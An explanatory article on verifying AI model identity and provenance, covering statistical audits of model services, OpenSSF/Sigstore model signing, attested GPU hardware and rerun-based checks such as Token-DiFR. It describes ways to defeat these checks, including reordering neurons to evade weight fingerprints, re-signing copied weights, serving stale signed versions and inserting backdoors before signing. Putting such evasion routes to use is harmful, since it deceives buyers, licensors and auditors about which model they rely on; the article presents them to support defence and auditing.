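# Tests of the identity and provenance of AI model weights

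## What counts as the same model

Tests of model identity check whether an AI model is what its supplier claims. The model may be a downloadable file, a service behind an interface, or a product built from an earlier model. In each form, people buy, license, audit and regulate it under a name, and a supplier can keep the name while changing what runs under it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this in April 2025. An update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company rolled it back within four days, but the label "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout. Anyone who had tested GPT-4o the week before had no way to tell whether the results still held for the model offered under that name.

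### The parts of a model and the operations that change it

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The architecture is the plan of the calculation, including the number and width of the layers and which operations run in which order. The weights are the numbers used in that calculation, billions of them in a large model, and training adjusts them step by step. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is a checkpoint. A checkpoint usually comes with other files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists configuration files, tokenizers (the tables that cut text into tokens) and training logs among the files that can make up one model.

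Most people use a deployment rather than a checkpoint directly. A deployment is the model as someone serves it: the weights in some number format, a system prompt (standing instructions the provider puts before the user's text), sampling settings and the software that runs the model. Ristea and Mavroudis also include retrieval pipelines, misuse classifiers and hardware, and note that providers update these layers on their own schedules. The sampling settings matter for everything that follows because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one unchanged deployment can answer the same question differently twice.

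Several operations turn one model into another. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to about a quarter, but it leaves 16 possible values for each weight instead of 65,536, so nearly every weight changes slightly when it is rounded to the nearest one. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. An adapter has a similar effect but leaves the original weights unchanged. The developer trains a small set of extra numbers and stores them in a separate file, and the software adds their contribution when the model runs. Pruning deletes weights, or whole neurons, that contribute little.

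Merging combines the weights of two models that share an architecture. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) merged models with the formula (1 − λ)θ + λθ′, where θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and λ, the share of the second model, was 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher, without copying any of its weights. The student may have a different architecture and size.

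A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. A model's lineage is the chain of models and training steps that produced its weights.

### Who needs to check

The buyer of a service sees the text it returns but not the machine that produced it. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, study relays, which are companies that resell access to many developers' models through one interface. A relay that charges for a large model and secretly runs a small or quantised one keeps the difference in cost. However, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that the same replacement can come from misconfiguration or cost control, so a failed identity test does not by itself establish fraud.

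Open weights (weights that the developer has published) carry a different risk, because users often download them from a hub such as Hugging Face, and anyone who controls the hub could alter the files. CoSAI proposes that the producer sign the files and that the user verify the signature just before loading them.

Developers who license their weights, or keep them secret, want to be able to recognise them in someone else's product. To show what is at stake, the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites GPT-4's reported training cost of over $100 million and the 2024 leak of a model named Miqu on Hugging Face.

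Auditors need identity checks because their findings apply to one version. An auditor may certify a model before release and then have no way to tell whether the public received the same one. Even a dated version name helps little. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values of system_fingerprint for six model names, holding the prompt, seed and settings fixed. OpenAI attached this field to its responses to identify the configuration that served them. The name with the fewest different values, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37, and the name with the most, the undated gpt-4.1, returned 223. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the field covers, so the counts are good evidence that something in the serving stack kept changing but weak evidence that the weights did.

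### Four senses of "same"

A downloader, a buyer, a licensor and an auditor can all ask whether two models are the same and mean different things by it.

*Same file* means identical bytes. Comparing digests, the short fixed-length values that a cryptographic hash function computes from files, is enough to check this. If two files differ by even one bit, their digests will, for all practical purposes, differ too.

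*Same computation* means that the output came from running the claimed weights through the claimed architecture, so each possible input gives the same next-token probabilities as the claimed model would. For a service, the claim is that the provider ran those weights on this user's request.

*Same outputs* means that the answers follow the same probability distribution on a stated list of requests. Miao and colleagues write it as

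P_sus(· | x, c) = P_ref(· | x, c) for every (x, c) in Q,

where x is a prompt, c the settings that the auditor asks for, Q the list of audit requests, and the two P's the distributions of answers from the suspect service and from the reference (the trusted copy, endpoint or recorded outputs used for comparison). Q is finite. Two different models can agree on all of it and part ways on the next prompt.

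Two models have the *same ancestry* if their weights descend from the same earlier weights, even if the models no longer behave alike.

Identical files run in the same software with the same settings perform the same computation, and the same computation gives the same outputs. But models that give the same outputs may compute them differently, and models that perform the same computation may be stored in different files. The table applies each sense of "same model" to six cases that come up in practice.

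| Case | Same file? | Same computation? | Same outputs? | Same ancestry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File saved in another format, values unchanged | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4-bit copy | No | No, the weights are rounded | Close; a sensitive test may tell them apart | Yes |
| Fine-tune | No | No | Changed most where the new training pushed | Yes |
| Merge of two models | No | No | Somewhere between the parents, or unlike both | Yes, with two parents |
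| Distilled imitation | No | No | Similar on the kind of prompts it imitated | Not through the weights, unless the student started from a copy of the teacher |
| Same weights, new system prompt | Yes | Yes, on a longer input | No | Yes |

Even a change of file format, the mildest case, changes a model's digest. CoSAI mentions hubs that offer one model as both Safetensors and pickle files, two formats for storing numbers. The digests of the two files will differ even though both are genuine copies. Adapters cause the reverse problem, because the base file keeps its digest while the deployed model, with the adapter loaded, behaves like a fine-tune.

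Whether a quantised copy is "the same model" depends partly on what the supplier promised. For a service that claims Qwen3.5-27B, Lu and colleagues accept the developer's own 8-bit release as legitimate but treat the developer's own 4-bit release as a substitute. Both are official files with rounded weights, so the line between 8 and 4 bits cannot be derived from arithmetic alone. An auditor has to specify in the claim, before testing, which releases count as the same model.

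The system-prompt row poses a problem for tests that judge a model by its outputs. In tests of coding agents (programs in which a model edits and runs code), Lu and colleagues found that three legitimate configurations of Qwen3.5-27B behaved less like its default configuration than three derivatives did. A test that measures only distance from the default will therefore accept those derivatives if it accepts the legitimate configurations.

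Researchers disagree about whether a distilled model counts as a descendant of its teacher. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) evaluates its method on LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 model instances built on seven foundation models, which counts distilled models as related, along with fine-tuned and merged ones. A licensor has good reason to do the same, since a faithful imitation can take away as many customers as a stolen copy. But Liu and colleagues note that fingerprints read from the weights are typically weak against distillation, as one would expect, since the student model never contained the teacher's weights.

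Similar outputs do not establish shared ancestry. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by the tokens they favour. It reports a similarity score of 0.40 for GPT-2 and OPT, which two companies trained independently on overlapping web text, and the same score for a fine-tuned model and the base whose weights it inherited. If inheritance and independent training can produce the same pair of fingerprints, no score computed from those fingerprints can show which one occurred. More queries would not help, because the fingerprints do not contain that information.

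Under European law, whether two models count as the same depends on both their ancestry and who did the work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that distillation, quantisation and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends. The Commission therefore counts everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model, whether before or after release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the AI Act. A single "model" in a regulator's records may therefore cover dozens of checkpoints with different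 digests and behaviour, whereas CoSAI asks for a new signature each time someone fine-tunes, distils or quantises a model.

### Different numbers, same function

The gap between "same file" and "same computation" is easiest to see in a network small enough to write out. Take one input x and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. The output adds up the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. With incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 4 and 5, the function is

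f(x) = 4 · max(0, 2x) + 5 · max(0, −x),

and the stored array is (2, −1, 4, 5). An input of 1 gives 8, and an input of −1 gives 5.

Now swap the neurons, each with both of its weights. The array becomes (−1, 2, 5, 4) and the function becomes

f(x) = 5 · max(0, −x) + 4 · max(0, 2x).

All four stored numbers have changed places, but the function is the same sum with its terms in the other order, so it still returns 8 and 5 and agrees at every other input. The outgoing weights must be swapped along with the incoming ones. Swapping only the incoming weights gives (−1, 2, 4, 5), which returns 10 instead of 8 for an input of 1.

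The neurons in a layer of 4,096 can be arranged in 4,096 factorial orders, a number with more than 13,000 digits, and each order gives a different file for the same function. (On real hardware the last decimal places of the output may differ, because computers round after each addition and the order of a long sum affects the rounding.) Someone who copies a model can therefore reorder its neurons to change its digest and disrupt a position-by-position comparison of its weights, without reducing the model's quality.

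The same fact also provides evidence of ancestry. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) compares two models by finding the transformation that best aligns them, among those that leave a model's behaviour unchanged, such as rotations of its internal coordinates. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, the best transformation changes almost nothing, because nothing in fine-tuning would move the whole model into new coordinates. Aligning independently trained models takes an arbitrary transformation. When many transformations are possible, a near-perfect match without one is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This simple version of the argument fails if a copier deliberately reorders the neurons, which is why Liu and colleagues count reordering among the changes that a weight-based fingerprint has to survive.

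### Deciding under chance

Digests either match or differ, but comparing outputs takes statistics because they vary by chance. Miao and colleagues build their audit from simple choices, such as picking a number, because different models tend to pick different answers. Suppose the claimed model, asked for a number from 1 to 10, answers "7" half the time. An auditor asks a suspect service the same question 20 times and gets "7" five times, when about 10 would be expected from the claimed model.

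The *null hypothesis* is the statement that the auditor tries to refute, in this case that the service also answers "7" half the time. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives 5 heads or fewer, or 15 or more, in 4.1% of series, so a result of 5 heads has a p-value of 0.041. The auditor chooses a threshold beforehand, called the significance level, which is commonly 5%. Since 0.041 is below 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

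An honest service would fail this test by chance in 4.1% of audits. This is the test's *false accusation rate*, the probability that it rejects a true claim of identity. Its *power* is the probability that it rejects a false claim, which depends on how the substitute model answers. The test detects a substitute that answers "7" one time in five in 80% of audits, but one that answers "7" two times in five in only 13%. Asking 100 times instead of 20, with a suitably adjusted cut-off, raises the 13% to about 46%.

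Interpreting a verdict requires knowing both the test's false accusation rate and its power. Passing a test with low power is only weak evidence that a service is honest. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% chance that the service is honest, because that chance also depends on how common cheating is. If 10 services in 1,000 cheat, a test with a 5% false accusation rate and 80% power will flag about 8 cheating services and about 50 honest ones.

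Tests also differ in their null hypothesis. In Miao and colleagues' audit, it concerns the distribution of answers, and they state that their test assesses an endpoint's behaviour and does not verify the weights. A relay that adds a hidden system prompt can therefore fail even if it runs the model it advertises. Tests of ancestry start from the opposite presumption. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes independence tests, whose null hypothesis is that two models were trained separately from different random starting weights. Rejecting it means alleging that the models are related, so a wrong rejection hurts a developer who copied nothing. Liu and colleagues use neutral terms for the errors, calling it a false match when a test accepts an unrelated model and a false miss when it rejects a genuine or derived one.

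Many studies report an *AUROC* (also written AUC) instead of error rates at a fixed threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false case, with ties counting half. If three derivatives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for similarity to a source model, and three unrelated models score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the derivative scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

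AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but this means it can make a test look more reliable than it is in use. Lu and colleagues ran an earlier method, Model Equality Testing, on services that claimed to serve GPT-5.6 Sol. Its scores separated substitutes from honest services with an AUROC of 1.000, but its 5% threshold was in the wrong place, so it flagged honest services significantly more than 5% of the time. A buyer who wants to end a contract over the result needs to know the error rate at the threshold.

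### Verifying a claim and identifying a model

Verifying that a model is X requires one reference, a trusted source of X. Identifying an unknown model requires a reference for every candidate, and the result can be correct only if the model is among the candidates. Miao and colleagues first test the relay against the advertised model. If the test rejects, they compute how probable the observed answers would be under each candidate in a pool, and take the candidate with the highest probability as the substitute. Some candidate always ranks highest, so this method picks the wrong model when the real substitute is missing from the pool.

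A longer list of candidates also makes a coincidental match more likely. If each of 41 wrong candidates had an independent 1% chance of resembling the suspect closely enough to pass, at least one would pass in about a third of cases. Identification can still work well among known models. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, which uses eight crafted queries to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy.

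Success at identifying a model from a list does not imply success at verification. Lu and colleagues explain that a cheap derivative of the claimed model usually resembles that model more than any other on the list, so an identifier returns the advertised name and misses the substitution. But an honest provider's unusual but legitimate configuration may resemble a different model more closely. Ristea and Mavroudis add that auditors need to know whether a deployment has changed since they examined it. An identifier could correctly return "GPT-4o" every month while the weights and prompts behind the name changed.

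## Hashes and signatures of model files

*Same file* is the easiest of the four senses of "same model" to test. Software distributors have published digests and signatures of their files for decades, and model signing adapts these methods to large collections of weights.

### Digests and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function for models, produces 256-bit digests, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added, the digest begins ef537f25, and the remaining characters look just as unrelated.

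Anyone can compute a file's digest, but nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same one. Trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts. Finding any two files that share a digest would take about 2^128 attempts, which is also impractical. A dishonest producer who could make such a pair could submit one file to an auditor and ship the other.

Comparing digests only helps if the user has a trustworthy digest to compare with. An attacker who can replace the weights on a hub can probably also replace the digest printed next to them. A digital signature deals with this problem. The signer generates a linked pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and users check with the public key that the signature belongs to exactly that message. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature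 that passes this check without the private key. The message can be a short list of digests, so one signature can cover hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Users still have to get the public key from a reliable place, but they can do that once and use it to check every model signed with the matching private key.

### How OMS signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for this in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as a standard for models of any format and size. A Python tool called model-signing implements it. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

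1. The signer's tool computes a digest for every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer files. It can also cut large files into pieces and hash those in parallel.
2. The tool writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The tool saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a separate file, named model.sig by default. The model's own files stay as they were.
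5. The user's tool checks the signature against the signer the user expects. It then recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the signed list. Verification succeeds only if everything matches.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix signed files that don't belong together. For example, the tokenizer of one release and the weights of another would each pass verification. Signing the whole model as one archive would prevent this, but someone who needs only part of the model would have to download and check all of it. A manifest avoids both problems. In CoSAI's example, a hub offers one model in several formats, and a user can check just the files in the format they load.

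### Changing one weight

Suppose a producer signs a folder that contains a configuration file, a tokenizer and two files of weights, and someone then changes one of the weights from 0.5 to 0.50390625. This is the next larger number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and it differs from 0.5 in a single bit.

The digest of one weight file changes and the other three stay the same. The signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest is unchanged, but the recomputed list of digests differs from it in one line, so verification fails. Red Hat ran a similar test on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. After Red Hat signed the model and deleted its configuration file, the tool reported "Signature mismatch". According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool's release notes, the error has also included details of the cause since version 1.1.0.

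A hash mismatch proves that the model folder differs from the one the producer signed. It doesn't show who changed the folder or whether the change matters. Changing one weight among billions by less than 1% would rarely alter an answer, but it causes a mismatch, as does a planted backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger). An incomplete download also causes one. IBM tells users to confirm that they have fetched the large weight files before they verify a Granite model, since a Git checkout can contain small placeholders instead.

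If the user now converts the two weight files from pickle to Safetensors and deletes the originals, verification fails again even though every number is the same, because two signed files are missing and the new ones are not in the manifest. The documentation page for Sigstore's *model_signing* mentions tensors (the arrays of weights inside a file) as a possible unit for hashing, but the tool supports only files and pieces of files. Digests of the tensors' values could still match after a change of format, but not after quantisation.

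A user might instead keep the originals and put the converted files beside them. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list, which lets this folder pass the check. But if the software loads the converted files, it runs weights that the check did not cover.

| What happened | Result of verification | Effect on the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing since signing | Succeeds | None |
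| One weight moved to the next number | Fails | Usually none that anyone would notice |
| Weights saved in another format | Fails | None |
| Backdoor added after signing | Fails | Normal until the trigger appears |
| Backdoor added before signing | Succeeds | Normal until the trigger appears |
| Adapter loaded from another folder | Succeeds | Like that of a fine-tune |

When used to test whether two files are identical, a hash comparison has a false accusation rate of practically zero and a power of practically one, at least if the tool works correctly and the user fetched every file. When used to test whether a file holds a faithful version of the producer's model, it wrongly rejects every legitimate conversion.

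### Keys, identities and the public log

OMS leaves the choice of key to the signer. A bare key is simplest, but users must learn from another source whose key it is. A certificate, issued by a certificate authority or by the signer, ties a public key to a name. The tool also works with hardware devices that hold the private key. Long-lived keys are a known risk because anyone who steals one can sign malicious files with it. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example.

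Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to guard such a key. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated training pipeline presents its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. The service records the signature and certificate in a public log from which it can't remove entries. The signer receives a proof that the entry is in the log, and users can check the signature with this proof long after the certificate expires.

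The log can expose misuse but not prevent it. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the signature will verify, but it will also appear in the public log, where the company can find it if someone checks. The package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity and describes the program for doing so as still in development. Signatures made with ordinary keys or certificates lack this safeguard because their signature files contain the key or certificate but no log entry, so a thief can sign this way with a stolen key and leave no public trace.

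Public logging does not guarantee that every user gets the same model, although Google's announcement of the tool's first stable version argues that it does. A producer can sign and log two versions, and a hub can then send one to some users and the other to the rest, with both passing verification. An investigator could discover from the log that two versions exist, but users would have to compare digests to find out that they had received different ones.

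### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company began signing all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue with OMS in March 2025, before the specification was formally announced. These models carry a "Signed" badge, and users can verify a download with the open-source tool and NVIDIA's public certificate. Users following NVIDIA's instructions fetch that certificate from the same catalogue service as the model, so an attacker in full control of the service could replace both. Users are better protected if they reuse a stored copy of the certificate, or compare it with a copy from elsewhere, than if they download it again each time.

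IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore with an IBM email address and IBM's own login service, and users must enter both to verify a model. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing uses. The text of IBM's instructions gives the tool's version as 1.0.1, but the command installs 1.1.1.

The verifier's version matters because the software has had bugs. In version 1.0.1, Sigstore fixed one that made the command-line tool report success and return a success code even when a signature failed verification, so an automated pipeline could have loaded a tampered model. The same release restored support for an experimental signature format from version 0.2 that some producers were already using. It deliberately reproduces the old format's bugs so that those signatures still verify. Version 1.1.1 came out on 10 October 2025, and Sigstore still listed it as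 the latest in May 2026.

The large public hubs are further behind. OpenSSF describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's hub, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Hugging Face had no such feature when a contributor to the signing project proposed how one could work (ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*). This gap is large because Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Producers can still sign their own files before uploading them, as IBM does. But a signature protects only users who verify what they download, and neither NVIDIA nor IBM says how many do.

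### From signatures to provenance records

A signature on a manifest makes a narrow statement about which files the signer released. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, distinguishes signing a file (or its digest) from signing a statement *about* a file. The second is an attestation, and it can say much more. CoSAI sorts the statements that someone might sign about a model into three kinds:

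- An *integrity claim* says that model X has a certain digest, as attested by identity A.
- A *provenance claim* says that model X came from following process P with inputs I, as attested by identity A, who need not be the producer. For a fine-tune, the inputs would include the base model and the training examples.
- A *property claim* says that model X has some property, for example a certain score on a benchmark.

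CoSAI proposes that organisations build up to these in stages. At the first level, they sign a model as an opaque file. At the second, they chain signatures, so that a derivative's record refers to its parent's signed record. At the third, they sign structured records of how they made and tested the model, and software automatically applies policies to those records. A company could, for example, refuse to run any model whose record lists an untrusted dataset. OMS has room for such records, but Maruseac and colleagues list training data, model version and hardware among the details still to be added, so a plain OMS signature belongs to the first level.

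The GitHub proposal by ralphbean follows one model from its producer to a production server. The producer signs the model and adds a provenance record and a list of components. The hub signs the files it received. A company's security team downloads the model, checks the earlier records and signs its own verdict, and a quality team adds test results. The production server loads the model only if it finds the signatures it requires from both teams.

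Each record refers to the model by a root hash, a single digest computed from the digests of all the model's files, so later participants can add records without changing the model. But if the producer's original signature also covers the files that hold other records, removing one of those records invalidates the producer's signature.

A signed provenance record can still be false. In CoSAI's scheme, users decide which identities to trust and then believe the claims those identities sign. If a claim turns out to be false, users can trust its signer less in future. This is a reasonable sanction, but it only works if somebody discovers the falsehood. The digest in the claim does not help with that, because it identifies the model but contains no information about how the model was made.

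### Does a signature mean it is the right model?

Anyone can sign a model file, so a valid signature doesn't prove that a downloaded model is the right one. In a demonstration, Red Hat downloaded IBM's Granite from Hugging Face, signed it through Sigstore and verified it against the signer's own identity (a placeholder email address in the published example). The tool printed "Verification succeeded", although the signature did not come from IBM's Granite team. The result is meaningful only if the user knows beforehand which identity to expect.

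The expected signer may also be someone other than the developer. NVIDIA's example of a signed model from its catalogue is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature establishes which files NVIDIA published, but not whether they contain Meta's weights unchanged. For that, the user has to trust NVIDIA or compare the files with Meta's.

For the same reason, I think CoSAI overestimates how well signatures protect intellectual property when it suggests that they would let producers detect unauthorised distribution of their models. The signature is a separate file, so someone who copies a model can delete it and sign the weights under their own name, and the new signature will be valid. CoSAI argues more plausibly that an impostor could not pass off a model as the work of a producer who signs everything, provided that users know the producer does so and check.

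A genuine signature from the developer does not show that the developer's claims about the model are true. Help Net Security notes that a model card (the document that describes a model) may claim that a developer trained a model from scratch when it is really a modified copy of another. Signing the card would make the claim attributable but no more accurate. A signature also does not protect against tampering that happened before signing. According to Google, signing during training protects later users, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If the hub signs at upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, users also have to assume that nobody altered the model between training and upload. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, observe that public hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train.

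A malicious hub could also pass off an old version of a model as a new one. Suppose a producer signs a model in March and a corrected version in June, using the same identity for both. The hub could serve the March files, with their genuine signature, to everyone who asks for the June release. The tool checks who signed and whether the files match the list, and both checks would pass. To detect the swap, a user would need the digest of the June release from a source other than the hub, or a signed record that states the version.

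Quantised copies cause the opposite error, in which the right model fails the check. A 4-bit copy's digest has no detectable relation to the original's, so the original's signature can't be used to verify the copy. A chained signature would record a named party's claim that it made the copy from the signed original. This claim is easier to check than most provenance claims because quantising a model takes far less computation than training one. A sceptic who has the original and the exact recipe can repeat the conversion and compare digests, as long as the conversion software gives identical results each time. If it doesn't, or if the recipe is secret, the sceptic has to compare the weights directly.

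Hashes and signatures are weakest as evidence when the model runs on a remote service. A customer who sends prompts to a provider has no file to hash. The provider may keep a signed model on disk but load a different one, or load the signed one with a new system prompt, and the signature will still be valid. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an early tool that verifies a model inside a provider's cluster before a program that uses it can start. This protects the provider against tampered or incorrect files, but it does much less for the customer, because the tool checks only programs that the provider has labelled for checking, and the provider could leave the label off.

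An Internet-Draft by Sharif, an individual submission and not an adopted standard, proposes extending signatures to model outputs. It describes signing each answer together with the model version, training data and deployment configuration behind it, so that the customer could produce the signed statement in a dispute. But if the provider controls the signing key, it can attach the name of an expensive model to an answer from a cheap one. To prevent this, the signature has to come from something the provider can't use to sign false statements, such as hardware that measures what it has loaded.

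## Evidence of the computation behind a service or a training run

In addition to supplying a signature, a provider can support its claims about a remote service by running the model on a processor that reports what it has loaded, letting someone repeat part of the work, or attaching a mathematical proof to each answer. A developer can keep similar evidence about training. All these methods require the provider's or developer's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys defences against a dishonest provider, and the only one a customer can run alone is a statistical comparison of outputs.

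### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine's software cannot read. The processor can sign a report of the software it loaded there, and a distant user can check the report. For a model, the chain of trust has five links:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a signing key and vouches for it with a certificate.
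2. When the protected area starts, the processor computes a digest of the software it loads there. This digest is called the launch measurement.
3. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic, makes a report of its own. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the report lets a user confirm that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU running in its confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the two processors encrypt the traffic between them, and that the GPU releases the keys only after the attestation passes.
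4. The server program in the protected area computes a digest of the weights and adds it to the evidence.
5. The processor signs the evidence together with a random number that the user has just sent, so the provider can't reuse an old report. The user checks the signature and compares the digests with the expected ones.

The hardware measures the server program, which in turn measures the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that a user can still trust the result because the server's source code is public, the launch measurement shows that this code is running, and the code hashes the weights it loads. A provider that keeps its server program secret can't offer the same assurance, because the program might hash one set of weights and load another.

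A start-up report also provides little evidence about any particular answer. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that attestation certifies which software a device has installed but not what the device computes afterwards. A provider could show all users the report from one machine with the expected software and send their prompts to another machine. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) prevents this with a signed statement for each answer, which covers the model's digest, the input, the system prompt and the output. The digest includes the adapter as well as the base weights, so the check detects an adapter that an ordinary file signature can miss.

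The value of this evidence depends on who might be cheating. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says its strength depends on how well the trusted execution environment (TEE) works, how current the list of approved software is, and how far the user trusts the manufacturer's attestation system. Anyone who stole a manufacturer's root key could sign attestation reports for machines that don't exist.

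Physical access is a harder problem, because the suspected provider usually keeps the machine in its own building or rents it from a partner. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that current designs typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and suggests enclosures that prevent or record tampering. Attested hardware therefore provides good evidence when the provider is a reseller that wants to save on GPU time, but weaker evidence when it is a state.

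According to the same summary, current designs are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. They also tie the provider to particular chips. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that attestation on confidential GPUs does not extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips of Google and Amazon. But evidence of identity may come as a by-product of confidential computing hardware that developers install for other reasons. Anthropic says its two main reasons for using such hardware are the security of its weights and the privacy of its users' data.

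### Why honest reruns differ

A verifier who has the weights can test a service without special hardware by rerunning some of its requests. The verifier feeds in the prompt and the provider's answer together and computes the probabilities at every position in one pass, without having to generate the answer again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of this kind of pass at 3 to 5 times that of ordinary generation.

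A provider and a verifier often get different results even when both are honest, because the order in which numbers are added affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

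GPUs split long sums into parts and add the parts in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the software and the number of requests in the batch (the group of requests that the GPU processes together). Changing the order can change the result slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Horace He ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, are even less consistent because other users' requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks a token goes through.

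Software can fix the order of the additions, so a verifier can require an exact match if the hardware is also identical. But providers mix several types of GPU and write their own optimised code, so Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still need to allow for small differences.

### How a verifier sets the tolerance

Their main method, Token-DiFR, uses the way that most serving software draws tokens. The software gives each token a score, adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same noise, and only numerical differences in the scores can make them disagree. For each token in the answer, the verifier computes

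δ = (highest total) − (total of the provider's token).

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.4 for "cat", 5.3 for "dog" and 2.1 for "car". Then δ is 0 if the provider's answer has "cat" at this position, 0.1 if it has "dog" and 3.3 if it has "car". Rounding could explain a δ of 0.1 but hardly one of 3.3. The verifier caps very large values of δ and averages over many tokens. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest configurations.

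To set the threshold, the verifier runs the claimed model in every configuration it would accept and measures how large the average gets. Karvonen and colleagues did this for three open models, using about a million tokens per configuration. The honest configurations used two types of GPU, one GPU or four, and two software packages. They then introduced four faults: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of the model's intermediate results for the text so far, a wrong seed, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, which makes unlikely tokens slightly more likely. They judged each detector by its performance when it flags at most 1% of honest batches.

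On the two smaller models, the verifier could detect 4-bit weights and wrong seeds after 100 to 500 tokens, and the 8-bit cache after 1,000 to 5,000. The third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Its results varied so much between GPU types, even when the provider ran it honestly, that the verifier could not reliably detect the change in temperature with the standard score. When the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

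These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for an audit. The team fitted each detector to the fault it was supposed to find, but an auditor doesn't know in advance which shortcut a provider has taken.

Whether a provider passes also depends on which configurations the test accepts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the two software packages, Hugging Face's, performed the claimed calculation but deviated from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did. The team left it out of the accepted set for their main results. Including it would have kept the test from detecting the 8-bit cache, but without it, an honest provider who uses the package may fail.

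Sampling more requests raises the chance of including a substituted one, but also the chance of falsely accusing an honest provider. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model on 5% of requests, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one substitution. But if the verifier judges each request separately with a 1% false accusation rate, an honest provider has a 45% chance of failing at least one of the 59 checks. The verifier therefore needs a stricter threshold for each request, and longer answers to detect substitutions at that threshold.

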